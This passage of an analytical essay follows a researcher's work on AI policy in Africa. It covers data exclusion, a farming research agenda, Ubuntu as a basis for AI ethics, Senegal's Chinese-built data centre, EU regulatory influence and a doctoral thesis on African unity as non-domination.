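In May 2019 Gwagwa was still writing about China. In *Intelligence*, Gwagwa (2019) thought that China's AI exports might create centres of power beyond the reach of existing rules. His next large project was about development. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Deployments in Africa*, Gwagwa, Kraemer-Mbula and colleagues (2020) reviewed the literature using two existing lists of AI policy problems, one of them drawn up for developing countries. Both lists included fairness, privacy and jobs. They pursued fairness and jobs but set aside privacy and surveillance because they thought these less clearly needed a distinctly African policy. The choice is surprising for Gwagwa, but it fits his 2014 article, which judged Zimbabwe's surveillance by the general human rights test.

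The survey is most useful in explaining how AI could exclude people. About 92% of employed women in sub-Saharan Africa work informally, and in Uganda women without identity papers or utility bills can't open bank accounts. Software that learns from the records of existing customers has little basis for assessing these women, and may deny them loans or other services. The survey also distinguishes two uses of AI in farming by their effect on jobs. Forecasts of weather and yields could make farm work more productive and even increase the need for workers. Robots that pick crops or pull weeds compete with workers, but low wages and small plots give African farmers less reason to buy them.

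The survey also cites a 2019 count in which only 17 of the African Union's 55 members, not including Zimbabwe, had comprehensive data protection laws. It notes that data on African AI were scarce and often anecdotal, so it can identify likely problems but can't establish how common they are.

### A research agenda for farming

A companion report by Gwagwa, Kachidza and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Sub-Saharan Africa*, lists Gwagwa's affiliation as University College London. The report led to a paper on agriculture, which employs about 54% of workers in the region. Gwagwa was at Utrecht by the time that paper appeared in the journal *Patterns* in December 2021.

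*Road map for research on responsible artificial intelligence for development (AI4D)* (Gwagwa, Kazim and colleagues, 2021) covers the uses of AI in farming from planting to market, with examples of companies and projects, and ends each topic with questions for researchers. The questions include who should own the data that machines and satellites collect on a farm, how smallholders can benefit from them, and whether governments can rely on algorithms to run the schemes that supply farmers with seed and fertiliser. Another is whether AI will improve the terms on which women farm, given that they do nearly half the work but often lack equal ownership of the land.

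The authors recommend assessing the effects on rights, culture and the environment before automating any part of farming, and having independent African institutions do some of this research. They also want clear rules on data ownership, stronger regulation of companies that dominate the seed and pesticide markets, and better data infrastructure. Data ownership is probably the most important of these, because a company that sells most of the seed and also holds the data from the fields could build software that no competitor can match, and then charge farmers for advice based on data from their own land.

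The paper reports no fieldwork or interviews with farmers and is presented as "a road map and not the road itself". Some of its evidence is weak even for that purpose. It reports that a Kenyan start-up's software identified crop diseases with 94% accuracy, rising above 99% after adjustment, citing a CNN report about Google's laboratory in Ghana. Even if those figures are right, accurately sorting pictures of leaves does not show that the software saves harvests. The paper begins by warning that widespread automation may destroy African ways of life, but then repeats the 2020 survey's argument that robots make less economic sense in Africa, which is better supported, at least for small farms.

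One co-author, Matthew Smith, worked for Canada's International Development Research Centre, which helped to pay for the study, so the research agenda came partly from an organisation that funds such research. The same programme, AI4D Africa, later supported ten farming projects, including crop disease detection in Tanzania and Uganda, according to *Enhancing Africa’s agriculture and food systems through responsible and gender inclusive AI* (2025). Its targets included at least 100 farmers per project and a 20% improvement in yields or disease detection. Such results could show whether AI helps farmers. To measure harm, researchers would also have to follow farmers who lost work or were refused credit, and compare them with similar farmers the technology had not reached.

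Gwagwa also attended workshops in Ghana and Tunisia held by UN Global Pulse, a United Nations initiative on data and AI. *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* (Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard, 2022) reports that participants agreed unanimously that Africa should learn from the mistakes of richer countries and settle its values before it develops the technology. They asked for human control of AI, and in Ghana they wanted African countries to define their own ethical values so that regulation could reflect local cultures and religions. Because the participants were invited to workshops on AI policy, their agreement indicates what policy specialists wanted, but perhaps not what farmers or voters wanted.

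### Competition over African AI in 2026

African governments have since written much more AI policy. According to the 2020 survey, Mauritius had the continent's first full national AI strategy. Okolo (2026), in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future*, counts more than twenty countries with strategies or policy frameworks. Money and computing power remain scarce. African AI start-ups raised $14 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 0.03% of the world total, and only about 5% of African AI researchers can get the computing power they need.

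Foreign suppliers are competing to fill the gap. Huawei has pledged over $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories, and the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion plan for AI on the continent in November 2025. Western governments have focused more on research and ethical standards, but the United States has dismantled its aid agency, and there has been little news of an £80 million British-led programme announced in 2023.

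Okolo advises African governments to buy from several suppliers. That would reduce their dependence on China, but it wouldn't necessarily address Gwagwa and Garbe's concern about accountability. Okolo points out that the United Arab Emirates has armed and funded autocratic leaders and paramilitary forces in Africa, and that Russia has military partnerships across the Sahel, where democracy has declined.

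## Doctoral research at Utrecht on Ubuntu, sovereignty and African unity

Gwagwa wrote his doctorate at Utrecht University's Ethics Institute under Joel Anderson, Dorothea Gädeke and Jeroen Hopster. He belonged to the ESDiT programme, which the Dutch education ministry and the national research council fund, as he and Mollema note in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024). Gädeke had already written a book about domination in foreign efforts to promote democracy, and domination became the central idea of Gwagwa's thesis.

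Gwagwa's questions changed when he changed discipline. A network probe can detect that a provider blocked a website, but it can't establish why the blocking is wrong or who has the right to decide. He relied on Ubuntu, digital sovereignty and non-domination to address those questions.

Ubuntu is a Zulu word for the idea that each person's humanity is tied to that of others. The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti expressed a similar thought as "I am, because we are". Philosophers have since built different moral theories on Ubuntu. In one, which Gwagwa takes from Thaddeus Metz, people should value relationships in which they identify with one another and act in solidarity. In a more demanding version, human beings become full persons only by submitting to their community.

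Digital sovereignty is the claim of a state or a people to control the data, infrastructure and rules of its own digital life. Much of Gwagwa's later work is about what happens when a state and its people want different things.

Non-domination is a view of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit did much to revive. On this view, people are free when no one holds arbitrary power over them, even power that goes unused. In the standard example, a servant has a kind master who never interferes. The servant is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and would answer to no one. By the same test, a foreign company that hosts a government's files dominates that government if it could cut off access at will, even if it never does. The remedy is a check on that power, such as a contract that a court will enforce.

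### Ubuntu as a guide to AI ethics

Gwagwa's main work on Ubuntu is a 2022 paper in *Patterns* with Emre Kazim and Airlie Hilliard. They argue that Africans are excluded from both the benefits of AI and the writing of its ethics. Congolese cobalt goes into computer chips and African data into training sets, but most of the wealth ends up outside Africa.

They divide people who are poorly served by data into the "uncounted", who appear in no database, the "unaccounted", who are only partly represented because they have limited access to digital services, and the "discounted", who are in the databases but are too poor to interest companies or governments. These groups need different remedies. Better data collection could help the uncounted, though it would also expose them to the kind of register that Zimbabwe's regulator used to threaten protesters in 2016. It would not help the discounted,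 who are overlooked because they are poor.

In discussing how ethics is written, the paper draws on Anna Jobin and colleagues' 2019 survey of AI guidelines. The guidelines were converging on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but they differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Most of the guidelines came from rich Western countries. The shared terms therefore hide disagreement about their content, and the people who interpret them have a good deal of power.

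Autonomy is their clearest example. In Western medical ethics, respecting autonomy usually means letting people decide for themselves without undue pressure. The philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe finds a different idea in African traditions, in which a community helps its members understand their circumstances and choose freely how to live. If a clinic uses software to recommend treatments, staff following the Western view should explain the recommendation and ask the patient to consent. Staff following Ikuenobe's view might also have to involve the family before the patient decides. The patient makes the choice in both cases, so the two views differ, but less than a simple contrast between individualism and community suggests.

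The authors propose using Ubuntu to reinforce the shared principles rather than replace them. Ubuntu would supply virtues, such as generosity and compassion, for the people who apply the principles, procedures such as seeking consensus, and aims such as harmony and the common good. The authors don't test this on an AI system. They also write that communitarianism can be a virtue, a procedure and an outcome at once, which makes the scheme hard to use.

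The authors answer the objection that Africa is too varied to have one ethic by arguing that sub-Saharan countries share a history of slavery and colonial rule, aspirations formed in wars of liberation, and a broadly communitarian culture. They also blame a "neoliberal divisive agenda" for the insistence that Africa is not homogeneous, and cite African Americans' solidarity in the civil rights struggle as a model.

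Most of this doesn't answer the objection. A shared history gives countries a reason to bargain together, but India was a British colony too and nobody infers that Indians hold Ubuntu values. Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on whom it serves. The authors also cite the Zimbabwean spirit medium Nehanda Charwe Nyakasikana as someone who promoted good relations with European settlers, which is an unfortunate example because the colonial authorities hanged her in 1898 after an uprising against those settlers.

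Their evidence better supports a more modest reply. They acknowledge that communitarian ethics is not unique to Africa, and they cite the consensus politics of the Ashanti, in what is now Ghana, as a parallel. Ubuntu could therefore be one southern African version of an idea that many societies hold. That claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't explain why a regulator in Senegal should use the Zulu version. Their answer is partly symbolic, since they hold that relying on a value from the world's poorest region is itself a way of including that region.

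### Two criticisms from 2025

A 2025 article in *Ethics and Information Technology* found that when Ubuntu is used as a basis for AI ethics, it is unclear what makes an action right and what to do when considerations conflict. Suppose a bank could lend to a woman who has no financial records by analysing data about her relatives and neighbours. Compassion is a reason to make the loan, but if the neighbours object to the use of their data, the search for consensus is probably a reason against it. A list of virtues, procedures and aims does not settle which should take priority.

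Gwagwa and his co-authors could answer by adopting Metz's version, which at least has a single standard, the quality of people's relationships. But their paper also draws on the version in which personhood depends on submission to the community. They would have to choose one, because the two versions lead to different conclusions about a dissident.

The Ethics Lab at the University of Cape Town raised a different worry in 2025, that Ubuntu only softens existing frameworks. The paper is open to this objection because it aims to reinforce those frameworks. A fair reply is that a principle has different consequences once somebody interprets it differently, as with autonomy. The paper also calls for outsiders to ask Africans how, and on what terms, they wish to take part in the AI revolution. A real power to set those terms would do more than soften existing frameworks. However, that demand rests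 on fairness between peoples, so it would apply equally to Bolivians, who have no tradition of Ubuntu.

Later reviews suggest that the idea has spread further among scholars than among rule-makers. *AI inclusivity and the centrality of Africa* reports that Ubuntu has received particular attention in work on AI ethics, but that scholars still worry that Africans take little part in international regulation. *Whose responsibility?* finds that many scholars say global frameworks marginalize or exclude African values. Both papers review academic writing, so they can't show whether Ubuntu has changed a law or a product.

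### Digital sovereignty and Senegal's data centre

In 2023 Gwagwa turned from ethics to power in an essay for the journal Global Policy, written with Beverley Townsend, a South African researcher on data law and ethics at the University of York. *Re-imagining Africa's sovereignty in a digitally interdependent world* starts from the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of self-determination. In her account, peoples depend on one another, so a people can't govern itself simply by shutting others out. It needs relations in which nobody dominates, regulated by institutions in which all the parties participate.

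They find foreign domination by both American platforms and China. The platforms hold such a strong position in Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria that local companies struggle to enter the market. China finances and builds infrastructure and, they argue, also wants to control it. Some of their examples, such as a Nigerian gas pipeline and the railway from Mombasa to Nairobi, have little to do with data.

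The essay is more original about African governments. Gwagwa and Townsend accept that Africans have legitimate claims against foreign powers, but argue that some rulers use the language of decolonisation for their own ends. They say these rulers reuse biometric data in election campaigns, or agree to huge data collection schemes that escape democratic control. Zimbabwe and Angola worried them most, because of both countries' poor records on human rights and the rule of law. They don't name a campaign in which a ruling party misused biometric data, so readers must take that charge largely on trust.

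Their main case is Senegal, where President Macky Sall opened a Chinese-built data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar, and told his government to move all its data there from foreign servers. (The essay dates the opening to June 2022, but Gwagwa later gave the correct year, 2021.) Sall presented this as a gain in sovereignty, but Gwagwa and Townsend argue that it really strengthened China's economic interests in Senegal.

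Both could be right, because the move changed several relationships at once. Foreign hosts could no longer read or withhold the files, and Senegalese courts gained clearer authority over them. Senegal may have become more dependent on the supplier, if only that supplier can repair or upgrade the equipment. The government's records were also now in one place, which makes it easier both to run services and to watch citizens.

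By the standard of non-domination, the critics need to show only that somebody could have read or misused a file without having to answer for it, not that China actually read one or that Sall misused one. That depends on who maintains the servers, who holds the encryption keys, what the contract says about access, and whether a court or data protection authority can inspect the centre. Gwagwa and Townsend discuss none of this, so although the danger they identify is plausible, the Diamniadio case doesn't yet demonstrate it.

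They make four proposals:

- African countries should adapt their constitutional values to digital life, an approach known as digital constitutionalism.
- Acting through the African Union, they should diversify and strengthen their existing partnerships, with the EU on cyber governance and with the United States on African languages.
- They should write AI policies that fit local conditions while protecting human rights.
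- The United Nations and others should help to include companies and civil society in governance, so that states don't define digital sovereignty alone.

Utrecht University's *A manifesto for African digital sovereignty* counts five, because it includes the closing appeal for a relational idea of self-determination.

Constitutional protection answers the worry about African rulers most directly, if the courts are independent. The authors themselves describe a practical obstacle to the proposal to act together. When they wrote, the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data had fourteen of the fifteen ratifications it needed to come into force. It did so in June 2023, nine years after its adoption.

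### The European Union as ally and rule-maker

The second proposal fits awkwardly with the essay's own standard. Gwagwa and Townsend want the EU to help Africans reduce Chinese and Russian influence, and they call the EU's data protection and AI initiatives ethically desirable. But they begin the essay by noting that the EU is trying to shape AI regulation worldwide. Africans have no vote on EU law. If an African government relies on European money, expertise and model legislation, and its exporters need the European market, the EU has a good deal of power over it.

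The EU is arguably the safer partner. It publishes its laws, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, so its power is less arbitrary than that of a state or firm operating under a secret contract. Gwagwa and Townsend could have argued this, but they mostly take European good intentions for granted, which is inconsistent with the theory of non-domination. Their advice to diversify would still limit the risk.

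A year later, Gwagwa was much more critical of Europe in a chapter on resisting colonialism in AI, which Chatham House, a London policy institute, published in June 2024. He acknowledged that nobody seemed likely to coerce African states, but he called the EU's approach "a form of domination based on paternalism" because they might adopt European rules to keep their access to European markets, and so lose the chance to govern by their own communal values.

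"Paternalism" is probably the wrong word. A paternalist restricts people for their own good, whereas Gwagwa himself writes that the EU designed its rules to protect European markets and autonomy. The charge of domination is more plausible. The EU can change its rules without consulting the Africans who have to follow them, and by Pettit's test this power can count as domination even if it isn't coercive in any particular case. But by that test, any large economy dominates the smaller ones that sell to it unless something makes its power answerable, and Gwagwa doesn't say what would.

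In the chapter, Gwagwa also states as fact that China collects African biometric data to fill gaps in its training sets. In their earlier article, he and Lisa Garbe had only inferred this from the CloudWalk deal.

He still wanted Europe as a partner. He proposed an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different underlying values agree on common rules. He wanted it to draw mainly on Europe and the Global South, with Ubuntu as one of its sources. He conceded that communal values have downsides, but didn't say what they were.

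In his November 2024 paper with Warmhold Mollema, Gwagwa tried to reconcile the two views of Europe. They discuss the "Brussels Effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for how EU rules spread beyond Europe. They object more to how the rules spread than to their content, since poorer countries must comply or lose the trade.

They fear two injustices in particular. Cultural imposition occurs when powerful countries export rules and technologies that carry those countries' values. Hermeneutical injustice, an idea from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, occurs when a marginalised group's experience is missing from the common understanding because the group has had too little part in shaping it. One of their examples is an AI system that misses nuances in a user's language or doesn't recognise local concepts.

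Gwagwa and Mollema describe both injustices as forms of domination and cite Pettit, but they stretch the concept. Pettit separates obstacles that impose another person's will from those that merely "vitiate" a choice, as a shortage or an accident does. Vitiation makes people less free without anyone dominating them. Gwagwa and Mollema count it as domination when local developers can't afford to build their own models, or when popular AI products make local ways of thinking too hard to maintain. These may be serious losses, and a company that deliberately shuts out its competitors may well be dominating them, but expense or difficulty alone doesn't establish domination.

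They propose international agreement, first on which benefits and harms matter and then on how to coordinate and set standards. The EU would contribute expertise through the UN, where it couldn't be "a player and a referee simultaneously". This proposal answers the problem in the 2023 essay better than anything else Gwagwa wrote at Utrecht, because it puts a check on Europe instead of trusting it. But the EU would still decide what companies may sell in Europe, and exporters would have to comply.

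Gwagwa and Mollema also wanted the UN to regulate AI through binding or strongly steering rules. They rejected a proposal by Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution that the UN should only facilitate. But UN members had already adopted the Global Digital Compact, which Gwagwa and Mollema hoped to influence, on 22 September 2024, and it is not legally binding. If global consensus fails, they suggested developing AI locally and decolonising it.

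### African unity as non-domination

Gwagwa's dissertation combines these concerns. In the abstract, Gwagwa argues that the contest between the United States, China, Russia and the EU for digital power threatens African self-determination, because foreign algorithms and data systems hold arbitrary power over Africans' choices. Gwagwa now counts Europe among the threats, and also argues that some African leaders misuse the idea of unity to stay in power and suppress human rights, sometimes in alignment with China and Russia.

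He concludes that unity is still worth saving and argues that African philosophers have studied it much less than Ubuntu. He looks for a liberating conception of unity in the history of Pan-Africanism, the movement for solidarity among Africans and people of African descent, and proposes to rebuild unity around non-domination. His version is meant to balance communal and individual values, and to let Africans govern themselves collectively and resist unjust AI regulation.

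The case for unity is partly about bargaining power. A single government that objects to a supplier's terms may lose the contract, while fifty governments with a common position are harder to ignore. But a union strong enough to resist China or the European Union could also overrule its smaller members and silence their citizens. The principle of non-domination would limit that power. If the African Union adopted a common rule on government data, member states would need a real say in it, and a Zimbabwean journalist would need some way to challenge what Zimbabwe did under it.

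This also repairs a weakness in the 2022 paper. Ubuntu, at least in its more demanding version, offers little protection to someone whose community or government insists on conformity in the name of harmony. Non-domination helps to distinguish a community that supports its members from one that controls them, by whether they can object and be heard. Gwagwa had seen this danger long before he had a theory to address it. In Berlin in 2013, he complained that Zimbabwe had passed off impunity as national unity.

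The abstract leaves open the hardest practical question, which is how to achieve the new kind of unity. The leaders who misuse unity are often the ones who would have to negotiate it. A continental court or parliament with authority over data could check them, but they would first have to agree to create it, and they were slow to ratify even a convention on cybersecurity.

4TU.Ethics' *Publications in the Simon Stevin series* lists the dissertation as volume 36 of a series on the ethics of technology. The next volume, by J. Maas, also concerns non-domination in digital life, so Gwagwa was not the only one to take this approach.

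No readily available record shows what post he took after the doctorate or anything he has published since. The bibliography site csauthors lists four papers by him. The latest, the one with Mollema, came out six weeks before the date on the dissertation. The site omits his policy reports and essays, so he may well have published more.
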